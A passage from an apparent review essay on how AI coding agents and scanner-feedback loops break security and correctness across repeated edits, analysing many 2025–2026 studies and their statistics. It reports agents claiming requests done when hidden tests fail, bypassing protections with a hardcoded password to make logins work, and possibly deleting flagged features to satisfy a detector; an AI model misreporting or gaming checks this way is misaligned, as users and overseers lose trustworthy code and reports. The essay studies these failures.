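A reviewer can also report problems that do not exist. In *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, Deng, Fan and Meng (2026) used language-model agents to audit 200 web applications that people had built almost entirely with AI. Two agents, each with two sets of auditing instructions, produced 11,150 reports. Merging duplicates and dropping flaws that AI had not introduced left 2,125 candidates. An automated check and two human reviews reduced these to 1,186. Duplication accounts for most of the overall reduction, but the checks also removed 44% of the distinct candidates.

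Random error is a particular problem when a measure records only whether the count rose. If a reviewer reads the same unchanged program twice and reports a slightly different number of problems each time, the second count will be higher almost half the time. The share of programs in which the reviewer found more reliability problems after editing is close to half, and for two of the three models the average number of problems fell slightly. Chen and colleagues argue that comparing before and after cancels out some of the reviewer's bias. The comparison can cancel a consistent tendency to report too many problems, but not random variation. Reviewing some unedited programs twice would show how much random variation affects the results, but Chen and colleagues report no such control.

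Some of the reliability figures must also be wrong. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the paper gives 62.5% for Java, 58.1% for Python and 52.5% for the two combined, but a combined rate cannot be lower than both of its parts. The DeepSeek-V3 figures have the same problem, with an overall rate of 46.9% when the lowest rate for any of the six types of program is 62.5%. The scanner results are therefore safer to use, even though they cover less.

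### The same program in one request or several

Rawal, Chiang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Correctness and Security in Multi-Turn Code Generation*, tested whether 32 models write less secure code when they build a program over several requests than when they write it all at once. They turned each of 792 programming tasks into three conversations of three requests. *Expansion* conversations add functions step by step, *editing* conversations revise earlier instructions, and *refactoring* conversations reorganise the code without changing what it does. For example, one task asks for a function that runs whatever system command the user specifies. In the editing version, the user first asks for a fixed command and then changes their mind.

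All versions of a task have the same final goal, so the same tests apply. Some check whether the program works, and others run it and try to trigger a particular vulnerability. A failed security test is stronger evidence than a scanner's warning because it demonstrates the flaw. In the table below, the main figure is the share of all programs that were both correct and secure. The figure in brackets, calculated from the same results, is the share of correct programs that were insecure.

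| Model | One request | Expansion | Editing | Refactoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 51.9% (20%) | 30.8% (32%) | 41.7% (24%) | 47.7% (19%) |
| GPT-5 | 51.4% (17%) | 34.9% (25%) | 40.0% (26%) | 44.3% (19%) |
| GPT-4o | 42.7% (17%) | 26.7% (28%) | 29.4% (30%) | 35.6% (22%) |

Most of the decline is a loss of correctness. Compared with a single request, expansion lowered Claude Opus 4's share of programs that were both correct and secure by 21.1 percentage points, and its share of correct programs by 19.1. A larger share of the working programs were also insecure after expansion or editing. Results for Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 changed little after refactoring, which is the closest of the three to revising a finished program because the first request already asks for the complete function. These results suggest that code is most at risk when a request changes what the code should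 do.

The test method may explain part of the expansion result. Rawal and colleagues joined the code from all three replies, and pieces that a model wrote at different stages may not fit together. They did rule out long conversations as the main cause. OpenAI's o4-mini produced correct and secure code for 56.8% of a subset of tasks from a single request and 58% when two unrelated requests came first, but only 38.7% in expansion. Putting all three expansion requests into one long prompt gave 51.8%. The difficulty is in building on earlier code and instructions.

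In the editing conversations, all six models tested with *diffs*, which contain only the lines to be changed, produced fewer correct and secure programs that way than when they rewrote the whole program each time. For o4-mini, the share of correct and secure programs fell from 48.1% to 37.7% with diffs, and the share that worked but were insecure rose from 14.5% to 19.2%. A diff leaves the rest of the program exactly as it was, but a local edit can still make an existing check useless, for instance by adding a new path that bypasses it.

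Repeating a security instruction can also cause harm. Rawal and colleagues gave models a short description of the vulnerability to avoid, either with one of three requests or with all three. For o4-mini, o3 and GPT-4o, the description helped most when it came only with the last request. When it came with every request, some models wrote the right protection early on, then introduced errors by revising it after reading the description again. This could explain some of the damage GPT-4o did over ten rounds of security requests.

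Splitting a task into more requests lowered the scores further. On 50 expansion tasks, o4-mini's share of correct and secure programs fell from 54% with one request to 48% with three and 38% with seven, and stayed at 38% with ten. The other two models lost at most one more task between seven requests and ten. This looks more like levelling off than steady decline, although the sample is small. Each task also leads to the same final program however many requests it is split into, so the results don't show what would happen if a user kept editing that program afterwards. The tests examine only the final code, so they can't show when a protection disappeared or whether it was ever there.

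### Evidence from models released in 2026

The newest model in the ten-round experiment is Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, and no published study appears to have repeated the experiment on a model released in 2026. Kadam (2026), in *Beyond Passing Tests*, reviewed 628 studies of ways to improve AI-written code, and only 70 of them measured any quality other than the one they set out to improve. Most would therefore not reveal whether, for example, a method for making code faster also made it less secure.

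Newer models may do better. *Can AI find and repair insecure code?*, a research post, reports tests in which models' rates of finding and repairing vulnerabilities rose from about 50% for GPT-4o in October 2024 to about 75–80% for GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 in September 2025. In Kadam's own tests of thirteen current models, the more capable ones wrote more secure code, although leading agents still produced working but insecure code on about four in ten tasks in a benchmark built from real projects. Neither result shows what happens to a secure program over many rounds of revision.

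*Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026) tested a method in which a model criticises and rewrites its own program. On one benchmark, this raised the score of DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, a 2026 model, for working, secure programs by 11.0 points. The score of Qwen2.5-Coder, a 14-billion-parameter model, barely changed on another benchmark. The gain does not contradict the GPT-4o results, since a first draft usually has flaws to repair.

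The closest evidence on how damage might spread in current models comes from Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*. They tested a single edit rather than a series of revisions. In 20 places in real C and C++ projects, they removed a piece of code where a memory error had once occurred and asked an agent to write it again. Each task had two versions, one where similar code elsewhere in the project was mostly secure and one where it was mostly insecure.

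All five agents, including the more recent Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, wrote less secure code when the similar code was insecure. The share of secure results fell by 25 to 49 percentage points, averaging 35.4. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest drop, from 91% to 42%. In another test, three agents wrote new web applications next to existing ones they didn't need to read. The share of correct and secure applications fell by only 3.4 points on average when the existing applications were insecure, and rose by 4.4 when they were secure.

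In a long chain, the similar code would often be the agent's own earlier work. One missing check would then make the next more likely, so the break rate b would depend on what had already gone wrong. Secure code would also offer some protection, because agents copy good patterns too. The sizes of these effects do not apply directly to ordinary editing, because Sun and colleagues deliberately chose places where programmers had made mistakes before.

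Better detection does not prevent this copying. When Sun and colleagues asked the agents to review the insecure code they had just written, the agents identified the vulnerability in 69.9% of cases. Agents' ability to repair a flaw therefore does little to predict how often they will repair it in a chain where nobody asks for a review.

Records of real use also suggest that AI-written code gains vulnerabilities faster than it loses them. *SWE-chat* (2026) collects sessions between developers and coding agents, and compares Semgrep's findings before and after each saved change. Vibe-coded changes, where the user leaves the programming to the agent, introduced 0.47 findings per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.12 for human-only changes. New findings outnumbered fixed ones in both groups, and in code that humans and agents wrote together. People choose which tasks to hand over, so the gap between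 the groups may partly reflect differences in the tasks.

Deng and colleagues traced how 1,186 confirmed vulnerabilities in AI-built software arose, and found that fewer than one in five came about while the agent was revising the application. In 100 cases (8.4%), the agent had weakened or bypassed a protection to get something working. One agent responded to a login error by adding a second way to log in, with a fixed password written into the code. Another 110 cases (9.3%) came from changes that the agent did not carry through. For example, one agent added a check on access keys for new parts of an application but left 11 existing entry points without it. Those entry points had never had the check, so the change did not weaken them.

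## Does feedback from a security scanner stop the damage?

In the ten-round experiments, the model got no feedback when it broke something. Many coding tools, however, run a scanner after each edit, give the model the list of errors and ask it to fix them. These loops usually raise the share of security checks that pass, but they also cause some checks that passed before to fail, which can go unnoticed when the average rises.

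### Up to five repairs of a cloud configuration

*Does Fixing Break Security?*, by Agyekum and Santos, follows individual checks through such a loop. The artifacts are Terraform files, which describe the servers, storage and permissions that a customer wants from a cloud provider. A model wrote a configuration for each of 458 tasks on Amazon's cloud. One tool then checked the syntax, and the scanner Checkov looked for insecure settings. The model received a summary of the errors and wrote a new version. The loop continued until the file passed every check or the model had made five repairs.

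Agyekum and Santos tracked 30 security checks, such as whether a file turns on encryption for stored data. They used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Mistral Large, both available in December 2024, with several kinds of prompt and three levels of randomness. The study has 5,968 *timelines*, each of which is one task run under one set of conditions. These include 4,440 pairs of consecutive versions in which both versions have scanner results.

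At least one check regressed in 13.8% of timelines by an inclusive count and in 3.3% by a strict count. The paper compares the 13.8% with the 37.6% from Shukla and colleagues, but the first is a share of timelines and the second is growth in a count, so the comparison does not show that cloud configurations are safer than ordinary code.

### When one of two buckets loses its encryption

The gap between 13.8% and 3.3% comes from checks that apply to several resources. In the paper's example, a configuration has two storage buckets that both pass the encryption check. The model restructures the file, and one bucket now fails. The inclusive count records a regression because the check appears among the failures. The strict count does not, because it requires a check to pass for every bucket before the edit and fail for every bucket afterwards.

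Agyekum and Santos attribute about three-quarters of the inclusive cases to bookkeeping and defend 3.3% as the conservative rate. Yet the bucket in their example did lose its encryption, so the conservative rate leaves out at least one real regression. The inclusive count overcounts because it includes any check that passes somewhere in one version and fails somewhere in the next. A file that had one unencrypted bucket among encrypted ones from the start would count as regressing in every round, even if nothing changed.

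| Before the edit | After the edit | Inclusive count | Strict count | Did the file lose "every bucket is encrypted"? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both encrypted | Neither encrypted | Regression | Regression | Yes |
| Both encrypted | One encrypted | Regression | None | Yes |
| One encrypted | One encrypted | Regression | None | No, it was already false |

A count comparable to the last column would include checks that passed everywhere before the edit and failed in at least one place after it. The paper does not report that figure, but it must lie between 3.3% and 13.8%.

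Rates per timeline also understate the risk of each edit. There were only 4,440 pairs of versions across 5,968 timelines, so at least 1,528 timelines had no pair to compare and could not show a regression. Regressions occurred in 24.8% of repairs on the inclusive count and 5.2% on the strict one.

### A score that cannot fall

The average share of checks passed rose over the first four repairs and then dipped.

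| Repairs so far | Average pass rate | Timelines with scanner results |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.2% | 2,649 |
| 1 | 74.7% | 3,151 |
| 2 | 81.7% | 2,726 |
| 3 | 83.1% | 1,878 |
| 4 | 83.4% | 1,393 |
| 5 | 82.6% | 1,029 |

Earlier studies of Terraform repair reported only the best result so far. If three successive versions pass 20, 26 and 22 checks, the best result so far is 20, 26 and 26. That number can never fall, so it doesn't show the drop of four checks in the last repair. It is a fair measure of a tool that saves every version and returns the best one, but a user who takes the latest version gets 22. Even the best version may fail checks that an earlier version passed, since going from 20 to 26 could mean that the model fixed eight checks and broke two.

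The dip from 83.4% to 82.6% is weaker evidence of damage than it looks, because a timeline ends and leaves the average once its file passes every check. If all 364 timelines that ended between the fourth and fifth repairs had passed, the remaining 1,029 would have averaged 77.5% after the fourth repair, and the fifth would have raised their average by five points. Some of the 364 probably ended because of a syntax error instead, so the true change is unknown. The paper recommends stopping after three repairs, where the gains in the average become small, but the set of timelines in that average also changes from one repair to the next.

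### Breaks that mend themselves

For 36.6% of the 2,639 regressions in the inclusive count, the check passed again in a later version. In the strict count, the share was 44.0%. About 29% of the inclusive regressions were gone after the next repair, and only about a tenth of the rest went away later, partly because some arose in the final round.

Cuadron and Gupta saw a similar pattern in agents that received no scanner reports, where breaks were either fixed almost immediately or rarely fixed at all. Here, Checkov kept reporting the failure, yet more than half of the regressions remained at the end. This is possibly because the error list did not separate new failures from old ones, so nothing showed the model that its last edit had caused the failure. Agyekum and Santos propose adding a warning that a check used to pass, but they did not test it.

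Some corrections did not last. According to the paper, at least one check oscillated in 28.5% of timelines, going from pass to fail and back to pass, or from fail to pass and back to fail. The three checks that oscillated most all concern access permissions, such as whether a policy grants rights too broadly. The model may have been switching between versions that each satisfied some permission rules and broke others.

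The 28.5% figure is hard to accept. A check cannot oscillate without going from pass to fail, so every oscillating timeline should also contain a regression, but the paper counts 1,698 timelines with oscillation and only 823 with a regression. The paper does not explain the difference. The oscillation count may include changes across rounds that are left out of the regression count, such as those interrupted by a syntax error.

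### Does a larger edit do more damage?

Agyekum and Santos automatically compared the two versions of the file for each round that had a regression, and sorted these rounds by cause. They classed 79.0% as *restructuring*, in which the model added, removed or replaced whole blocks of the file, each describing one resource such as a bucket. In another 15.5%, a small edit changed a check's result, and in 3.6% the model deleted a security setting.

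The method tests for restructuring first, so a round that replaced several blocks and also deleted an encryption setting counts as restructuring. Deletions are therefore probably more common than 3.6%. Nobody checked the labels by hand. The paper also does not report how often the model restructured a file without breaking anything, so readers cannot judge whether restructuring is unusually risky.

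Comparing edit sizes tests more directly whether churn predicts damage. The model changed 140 lines on average in rounds with a regression and 54 in the other rounds. Much of this difference may reflect file size, because a longer configuration has more lines to change and more resources that can fail a check. By the paper's measure of text similarity, which accounts for length, about 21% of the text differed in rounds with a regression and 15% in the others, so the ratio falls from 2.6 to about 1.4.

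Chen and colleagues found correlations of only 0.07 to 0.16 between churn and damage. The difference in lines changed in the Terraform study is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.36. That is still modest, but it means churn accounts for roughly 13% of the variation in damage in the Terraform study, compared with at most 2.4% in Chen and colleagues' experiment.

The two studies count different things, which could explain much of this. Chen and colleagues compared the total number of faults at the start and end of a chain, while the Terraform study looked for any single check that went from pass to fail. Suppose one edit changes 50 lines, fixing one fault and adding one, and another changes 150 lines, fixing three and adding three. Neither edit changes the total, so neither would make a chain look worse by Chen and colleagues' measure. But the larger edit has more chances to make a passing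 check fail, which the Terraform study would count.

The scanners also differ in how well they detect missing code. Checkov fails a bucket that has no encryption setting, so it detects a rewrite that leaves out that one line. In the Python and Java programs, Semgrep could miss even a deleted validation function. If large edits do damage mostly by leaving things out, the link with churn would show up in the Terraform files but mostly not in the programs.

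Pooling both models and all prompts may also inflate the Terraform result. Chen and colleagues used one model and calculated a separate correlation for each kind of request. When the Terraform prompt included relevant security documentation, Mistral Large changed a median of 32 lines per repair and regressed in 38% of timelines, while Gemini changed a median of 8 lines and regressed in 3%. In the pooled data, anything else that made Mistral less reliable would therefore look like an effect of edit size.

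Chance could also explain part of the gap. If each of the four correlations is based on about 24 chains, their average of 0.11 has a margin of error of roughly 0.2.

Edit size is therefore a useful warning sign for this kind of file, but we don't have evidence that smaller edits would prevent the damage. To test that, an experiment would have to request the same repair both as a small patch and as a full rewrite. Rawal and colleagues nearly did this when they compared diffs with full rewrites, and the diffs did worse.

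In the Terraform records, only the logs for runs with added documentation include the model's name, and where a task ran more than once, consecutive versions in a timeline may come from different attempts. Two unrelated attempts would differ in many lines and several checks, so they would look like a large edit that caused regressions, affecting both the churn figures and the regression counts. All 194 timelines with a strict regression come from runs whose logs lack the model's name. Each set of conditions also ran only once, and models newer than these two may rewrite less or preserve more.

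### Three rounds in eight languages

*Secure Code Generation at Scale with Reflexion* (Datta, Aljohani and Do, 2025) reports a milder pattern. In Reflexion, a model sees its earlier attempts and feedback on each before it tries again. Five open code models each wrote programs for 1,404 tasks in eight languages. A static detector listed the suspected weaknesses, and the models revised their programs three times.

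| Share of programs rated secure | First attempt | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of five models | 70.74% | 76.74% | 78.40% | 79.43% |
| QwenCoder (best) | 72.86% | 80.20% | 82.83% | 84.47% |
| OpenCoder (worst) | 68.30% | 71.51% | 72.22% | 72.51% |

Every model improved in every round, but the average gain fell from 6.00 points in the first round to 1.66 in the second and 1.03 in the third. Regressions, meaning programs that went from secure to insecure, rose to about 1% to 2% of all programs. To gain 1.03 points in the third round despite these losses, the models must have repaired about 2% to 3% of programs, so they broke about half to two-thirds as many programs as they repaired.

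The same detector supplied the feedback and the final score. Datta and colleagues did not test whether the programs worked, so a model could improve its score by deleting the feature that caused a warning. They also rated every incomplete or mixed reply as insecure, so some apparent repairs may just be replies that finally contained a complete program.

### Improvement by the scanner's count and by hidden tests

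In *Static Analysis as a Feedback Loop*, Blyth, Licorish and colleagues (2025) ran tests as well as security scans, and found steady improvement over ten rounds. GPT-4o wrote programs for 470 Python tasks and revised them using warnings from Bandit, a security scanner, and Pylint, which checks general code quality. When each request listed two problems, the share of programs with a security warning fell from 45% to 13%, and the share that passed their tests rose from 37% to 47%. Many programs had stopped improving by the third or fourth round.

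The improvement was steady partly because the loop discarded any revision that lowered a program's overall score. About 5% of the proposed revisions had more security flaws than the version before. The loop would not discard all of these, because the score combines different kinds of problems. A minor security flaw subtracts 10 points and a style problem subtracts 3, so a revision that fixes four style problems but adds a minor security flaw raises the score, and the loop keeps it.

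Kadam tested a similar loop on newer models and compared it with asking for four separate answers and keeping the best. On a benchmark with hidden tests for both function and security, a single answer from Claude Opus 5.5 was correct and secure 74.9% of the time. The best of four answers reached 78.2% and the scanner loop reached 79.9%, but the gap between these two is well within the margin of error. Much of the loop's benefit may therefore come from having more attempts.

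These results need some caution because three figures in the same paper are identical to ones Blyth and colleagues had published for GPT-4o. The paper reports that the share of Claude Opus 5.5's programs with a security warning falls from 42.67% to 13.79%, which matches the result for GPT-4o in the version of Blyth and colleagues' loop that listed three problems at a time. The share of first attempts with style or maintainability problems is also the same, at 86.99%. Two models tested with different tools are unlikely to agree so closely, so this part of the paper does not count as independent support.

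*Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (Le, Jang and colleagues, 2026) compared four kinds of feedback. GPT-5.4-mini revised its programs over five rounds, and hidden tests then measured how many were both correct and secure. The table compares the improvement reported by each source of feedback with the improvement on the hidden tests, in percentage points.

| Source of feedback | Reported improvement | Improvement on hidden tests |
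|---|---|---|
| Attacks run against the program (FALCON) | 33.3 | 25.2 |
| The scanner CodeQL | 5.0 | 6.7 |
| A model that reads the code | 16.0 | none |
| Attack tests with expected results written by a model | 11.8 | −1.7 |

FALCON, the researchers' own system, separates attacking a program from judging the result. One model writes scripts that attack the program but does not predict what should happen. The system runs the scripts, discards any that fake a break-in, and checks a record of what the program did. Such records are easier to judge than source code. In a separate test, GPT-5.2 judged the records correctly 88% of the time and source code 61%.

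With FALCON's feedback, the share of correct and secure programs rose from 61.3% to 86.6%. The hidden tests also confirmed a smaller gain with the scanner's feedback. When a model read the code instead, its reviews indicated progress that the hidden tests did not confirm. The gains were much smaller in large existing projects, where FALCON raised the share of GPT-5.4's changes that passed the security tests from 20.3% to 25.3%, and the share that worked rose slightly.

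These are overall rates, so they don't measure how many secure programs became insecure along the way. *Detect Repair Verify for Securing LLM Generated Code* (Cheng, 2026) reruns a web application's functional tests after each repair, along with the security test that the repair was meant to fix. All 26 of the paper's security tests fail at the start, so they can detect progress but not the loss of a protection that already worked.

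### When repair outruns breakage

By the earlier arithmetic, with repair rate r and break rate b, repairs outnumber breaks only while the share of intact properties is below r/(b + r), so feedback loops help most at the beginning. In the first Reflexion round, the models repaired roughly a fifth to a quarter of the insecure programs. By the third, they repaired between 9% and 14% of the remaining insecure programs and broke between 1.3% and 2.6% of the secure ones. If the third-round rates held, the secure share would level off at 85% to 88%. The real limit is probably lower because the repair rate was still falling.

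Datta and colleagues suggest one round for every program, then further rounds only for those that still have warnings, stopping when regressions become nearly as common as repairs. This can help repairs outnumber regressions, because another round can't lower the detector's count for a program with no warnings but could raise it.

That does not work within a single file, because the model has to edit the file that contains the properties it should preserve. When 25 of 30 checks pass, which is close to where the Terraform average levelled off, another edit will raise the number of passing checks on average only if the chance of repairing each failed check is more than five times the chance of breaking each passing one. When 29 pass, it must be more than 29 times as high.

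This applies only to properties that the feedback covers. For the rest, r is close to zero, and every repair is another edit that might break them. If each repair has a 1% chance of breaking any given property, five repairs would break about 5% of these properties while the scanner's pass rate went up. The deleted username check would be among the losses, since no scanner rule requires it.

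## How often do coding agents break what already worked, and why?

The repair loops in the last section worked on one file or one short program at a time. Developers now give coding agents whole projects and make one request after another, often without checking each result first. In the largest study of such work, agents broke a previously passing test in about one request in 40. In about one in 15, they got the new request wrong but reported it as done. Agents then built on those mistakes, and later requests failed more often. The studies in this section all tested whether the programs worked, so they provide little evidence about whether the programs stayed secure.

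### Benchmarks that carry an agent's work forward

Most coding benchmarks reset the project to human-written code before every task, which hides any damage from the agent's earlier work. Several benchmarks from 2026 leave the agent's code in place.

*SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests coding agents on 100 tasks from 68 Python projects. Each task starts from an old version of a project and aims for the version its developers reached an average of 233 days later. For up to 20 rounds, one agent studies the tests that still fail and writes at most five requirements, and a second agent changes the code to meet them. The benchmark's *zero-regression rate* is the share of tasks in which no passing test breaks. It was below 25% for most of the 20 models, and only two models, both Claude Opus, exceeded 50%. If every task ran for the full 20 rounds, a rate of 25% would mean a regression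 in 6.7% of rounds, and 50% would mean 3.4%.

Regressions became more frequent in later rounds for 12 of the 20 models. This is weak evidence of a general trend, since 20 fair coin tosses give 12 or more heads about a quarter of the time.

*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark earlier called EvoClaw, divided the histories of seven projects in five languages into 98 milestones, each a group of related changes. Agents scored above 80% when they began each milestone from the developers' code, but the best score for an agent continuing from its own code was 38%. The score is an average over milestones, so one failure does not cancel the successes around it, and the drop suggests that the agents' earlier work made later work harder.

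The score combines *recall*, the share of the required new tests that the agent makes pass, with *precision*:

precision = (tests fixed + 1) / (tests fixed + tests broken + 1).

Agents added new features at a fairly steady rate throughout a project, while precision levelled off. But precision can be low even when an agent breaks very little. An average milestone has 17 new tests and 6,218 old ones. An agent that passes all 17 new tests but breaks 30 old ones has a precision of 37.5%, close to Claude Opus 4.6's 37.8%, even though 99.5% of the old tests still pass.

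*FEATUREARC* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten agents on building 73 features in four programming languages, with each feature split into two to ten stages. Each agent worked in one long conversation and never learned whether a stage had passed its hidden tests. Agents passed the first stage in 62.7% of runs and had the whole feature working at the end in 28.5%. A fall of this size can happen without agents breaking earlier work, because each new stage is another chance to fail. Agents that had passed every earlier stage passed the next one 70.1% of the time. Multiplying 62.7% by 70.1% gives 44%, close to the measured success rate of 44.4% on two-stage features.

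The effect of a failed stage on the next one is better evidence of harm. Agents passed the next stage's new tests 70.2% of the time after passing a stage and 22.6% of the time after failing one. Wang and colleagues found almost as wide a gap when they compared agents on the same stage of the same feature (72.6% against 29.0%), so hard stages following other hard stages don't fully explain it.

Three language models labelled the transcripts, and a human check of a sample mostly confirmed their labels. By these labels, the agent did not notice the earlier error in 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure. It noticed the error in 50 stages and repaired it in 34 of them.

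Only 3.3% of the runs that ended with a working feature had broken something the project could do before. The agents had far more trouble with code that had never worked than with code they had broken.

### A few percent, twenty times over

Cuadron and Gupta recorded what happened at every request in their 280 chains from 140 Python projects. Each of a chain's 20 requests starts a new conversation on the code left by the previous one, and the agent is not told that it is working on a chain. They used a language model to write the specifications from the tests that the projects' developers had added, and kept those tests hidden.

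A *silent miss* is a request that the agent reports as done even though its hidden tests fail. In the agents' first attempts at the chains, 6.5% of the 55,545 graded requests were silent misses and 2.5% caused a regression. These groups overlap, so 8.6% of requests added a new failure.

A typical request has about 50 hidden tests, so the chance of losing one particular tested behaviour is much smaller than 2.5%. Over 20 requests, however, at least one passing test broke in 23% to 43% of attempts, depending on the agent.

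The table shows how small failure rates compound in three agents' first attempts. The second column gives the chance that a request causes the first failure in its chain, and the third applies the survival formula from the first section to that rate.

| Agent | Failure rate per request | Predicted chains without a failure | Actual chains without a failure | Chains that pass every test at the end |
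|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.8% | 56.8% | 55.7% | 66.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4.6% | 39.0% | 36.1% | 51.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.1% | 28.7% | 27.5% | 38.2% |

The other seven agents fall between the first and last rows. The close fit does not prove that the rate is constant, because GPT-6 Astra's rate doubled from 3.3% in the first five requests to 6.7% in the last five and the prediction was still only three points too high.

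Cuadron and Gupta report that agents complete 95% of requests taken one at a time but only 51% of chains. Compounding alone would produce a bigger drop, because 20 independent requests with a 95% chance of success each would all succeed only 36% of the time. The 51% includes chains in which something failed but the agent fixed it by the end. Only 39% of all chains had no failure at any point.

Completion rates are a better sign of trouble. Agents completed only 66% to 84% of the requests inside chains, compared with 95% on correct human code. Much of this gap comes from *inherited failures*, which are tests of earlier work that already fail in the code a request starts from. The grader counts a request as complete only if all tests from earlier requests pass too. On average, 26% of requests were incomplete, but only 8.6% added a new failure. In the other 17% or so, the agent only left an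 old failure in place.

Different agents also often fail on the same chains and at the same requests. For 16% of the chains, no agent succeeded on its first attempt, and for another 16%, all ten succeeded. When two agents both failed in a chain, they first failed at the same request 44.6% of the time, compared with the 5.4% expected if their failures were unrelated. Replacing one model with another partway through a chain would therefore give less protection than their separate failure rates suggest.

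### Separating agent-written code from undetected mistakes

An agent's code differs from the developers' code in two ways. A model wrote it, which might make it harder to extend, and it may contain mistakes that nobody has found. A single run through a chain can't separate the effects of these two differences, so Cuadron and Gupta gave agents the next request from four different starting points.

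| Starting point | What the comparison isolates |
|---|---|
| Developers' code that passes all earlier tests | The baseline |
| The agent's own code that passes all earlier tests | The effect of who wrote the code |
| The agent's own code after a silent miss | The effect of an undetected mistake |
| The same code after one "verification failed" message and one attempt at repair | The effect of an outside check |

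Who wrote the code made little difference. Agents completed 93% to 97% of requests on the developers' code, and on average about one percentage point fewer on their own verified code. Individual models ranged from 3.6 points worse to 0.8 points better on their own code. The gap did not grow steadily with the number of earlier requests, which was at most 14.

This comparison leaves out some of the agent code most likely to cause trouble. To produce verified code, each agent could retry its earlier requests until the hidden tests passed. Depending on the model, 40 to 64 of the 140 projects never passed, and the agents' code in those projects might also have been harder to build on.

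Undetected mistakes made much more difference. The table below shows how often the next request failed its own new tests, so it does not count the old failure again.

| State of the previous request | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-6 Astra | Kimi K3 | GPT-5.6 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3.8% | 4.3% | 9.6% | 16.9% | 11.9% |
| Silent miss | 21.8% | 28.5% | 25.0% | 30.4% | 29.3% |
| Silent miss, then one message and one repair attempt | 15.1% | 17.7% | 18.7% | 24.7% | 22.7% |

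As the first section explained, the rise from the first row to the second is due partly to harder requests and partly to the faulty code. The faulty code seems to cause failures even on requests that involve different code. On those requests, agents' failure rate was still 14 to 26 points higher when they started from the faulty code than from the developers' version, though these figures come from few cases and have wide margins of error.

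The third row includes every mistake, whether or not the agent repaired it. One message therefore lowered the next request's failure rate by 6 to 11 points. Cuadron and Gupta emphasise a larger difference, between a failure rate of 3% to 12% on the next request after a successful repair and 23% to 31% after an unsuccessful one. That difference probably overstates the effect of a repair, because mistakes that are easy to repair may also occur in projects where the next request is easy.

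In the same runs, GPT-6 Astra failed more often as unfixed mistakes accumulated. It failed 8% of requests with no unfixed earlier mistakes, 16% with one and 40% with three. Harder projects also produce more mistakes, so these figures again reflect both the earlier mistakes and the difficulty of the work.

### What breaks, and why the agent does not notice

A language model classified the causes of the 4,787 failed requests in the ten agents' first attempts. Breaking existing behaviour was the most common cause of a chain's first failure, at 44%, but it accounted for 19% of later failures, when agents more often left part of the specification undone.

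An agent was more likely to break something it had added a few requests earlier than code the developers had written, at least in these small projects, where much of the code at the end of a chain is new. A previously passing test broke in 1,251 of the cases sorted as regressions. In 1,111 of those, the broken tests included some for a request the same agent had completed earlier in the chain. In 126, the agent broke only tests from the original project.

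In one chain, GPT-5.6 had to make some decorators stackable. A decorator is code that wraps a function to change how it behaves, and stacking means applying several to the same function. The agent searched the project's history for behaviour it should preserve. The latest commit, which the agent itself had written for request 8, had only just added the decorators, so the agent concluded that there was no earlier behaviour to preserve. It redesigned the decorators, and two of the tests for request 8 failed. The agent looked for unwritten properties, as a careful programmer would, but it took the code's newness as evidence that there were none.

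These labels are rough. On an earlier sample, two models chose the same label in only 55% of cases. In a further check, a model reran doubtful cases and concluded that the hidden test was stricter than the specification or conflicted with it in 795 of the 4,787 failures (17%). If the same share applied to first failures, GPT-6 Astra's true failure rate would be about 3.8% per request instead of 4.6%, and the survival formula would predict that 46% of chains have no failure instead of 39%.

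The agents ran tests before 97% of their submissions, but a passing run was almost no evidence that the code was correct. Submissions that followed one failed the hidden tests 8.3% of the time, compared with 8.6% for all submissions. An agent usually writes its tests from its own understanding of the request, so a misreading can end up in both the program and the test.

The FeatureArc results are similar. When a stage ended with the agent's own tests passing, the code passed the hidden tests for new behaviour 52.7% of the time, compared with 45.2% when the agent's own tests were failing. When its own test failed, the agent usually blamed the failure on something unrelated or already broken. Wang and colleagues counted 321 such explanations, but the agent had checked only 23 of them by first running the test on the earlier code to see whether it failed there too.

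A second agent is not much of a safeguard either. Cuadron and Gupta had each of their ten models review 2,180 finished implementations written by all ten, including its own. Half were wrong, and each wrong one had a correct counterpart by the same model. Although the reviewers could write and run tests, their verdicts were right 53% of the time, barely better than guessing.

As reviewers, seven models accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong implementations, while the three GPT models rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones. The GPT models accepted 68% to 82% of their own wrong implementations, but only 37% to 52% of those written by other models.

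The wrong implementations in this test were hard cases, because an agent had already looked at each one and considered it finished. Reviewers might do better on rough drafts. The best reviewer, Claude Opus 5.5, caught 23% of the wrong implementations and rejected 8% of the correct ones. Its rejections would be less reliable in ordinary use, where most submissions are correct. If 8.6% of submissions are wrong, as in the chains, only about one in five of its rejections would be justified.

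### What one outside message changes

When Cuadron and Gupta sent a "verification failed" message after every failed request and allowed one repair, average chain completion rose from 51% to 59%. Individual models gained between 1 and 22 points, and the gain was clearly above zero for seven of the ten. The message did not identify the mistake, so some agents can evidently find one once they know it exists.

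The repairs also broke some working code, as in the scanner loops. The share of chains in which a passing test started failing rose by 3 to 9 percentage points.

Specific feedback helps agents more than one extra attempt does. Agents fixed between a tenth and a third of their silent misses when told only that verification had failed, and between a quarter and a half when the message named the failing test. In a separate experiment with GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3, repeating the bare failure message for up to eight rounds raised the share of repaired misses from 30% to between 54% and 59%, with little gain after the fourth round. Naming the failing tests once repaired about as many misses as three rounds of the bare message.

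Occasional false alarms did little harm. In runs with GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, wrongly rejecting one correct submission in ten lowered chain completion by at most two points. About 98% of the needless repair rounds that followed left the code working. So a user who reports a problem whenever a result looks suspicious would probably do more good than harm.

In the experiment, however, the message always came from hidden tests that covered the request. A real user would first have to notice the failure, which is easy if a button does nothing but much harder if a program gives a slightly wrong total or accepts input it should reject.

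### The same task from two histories

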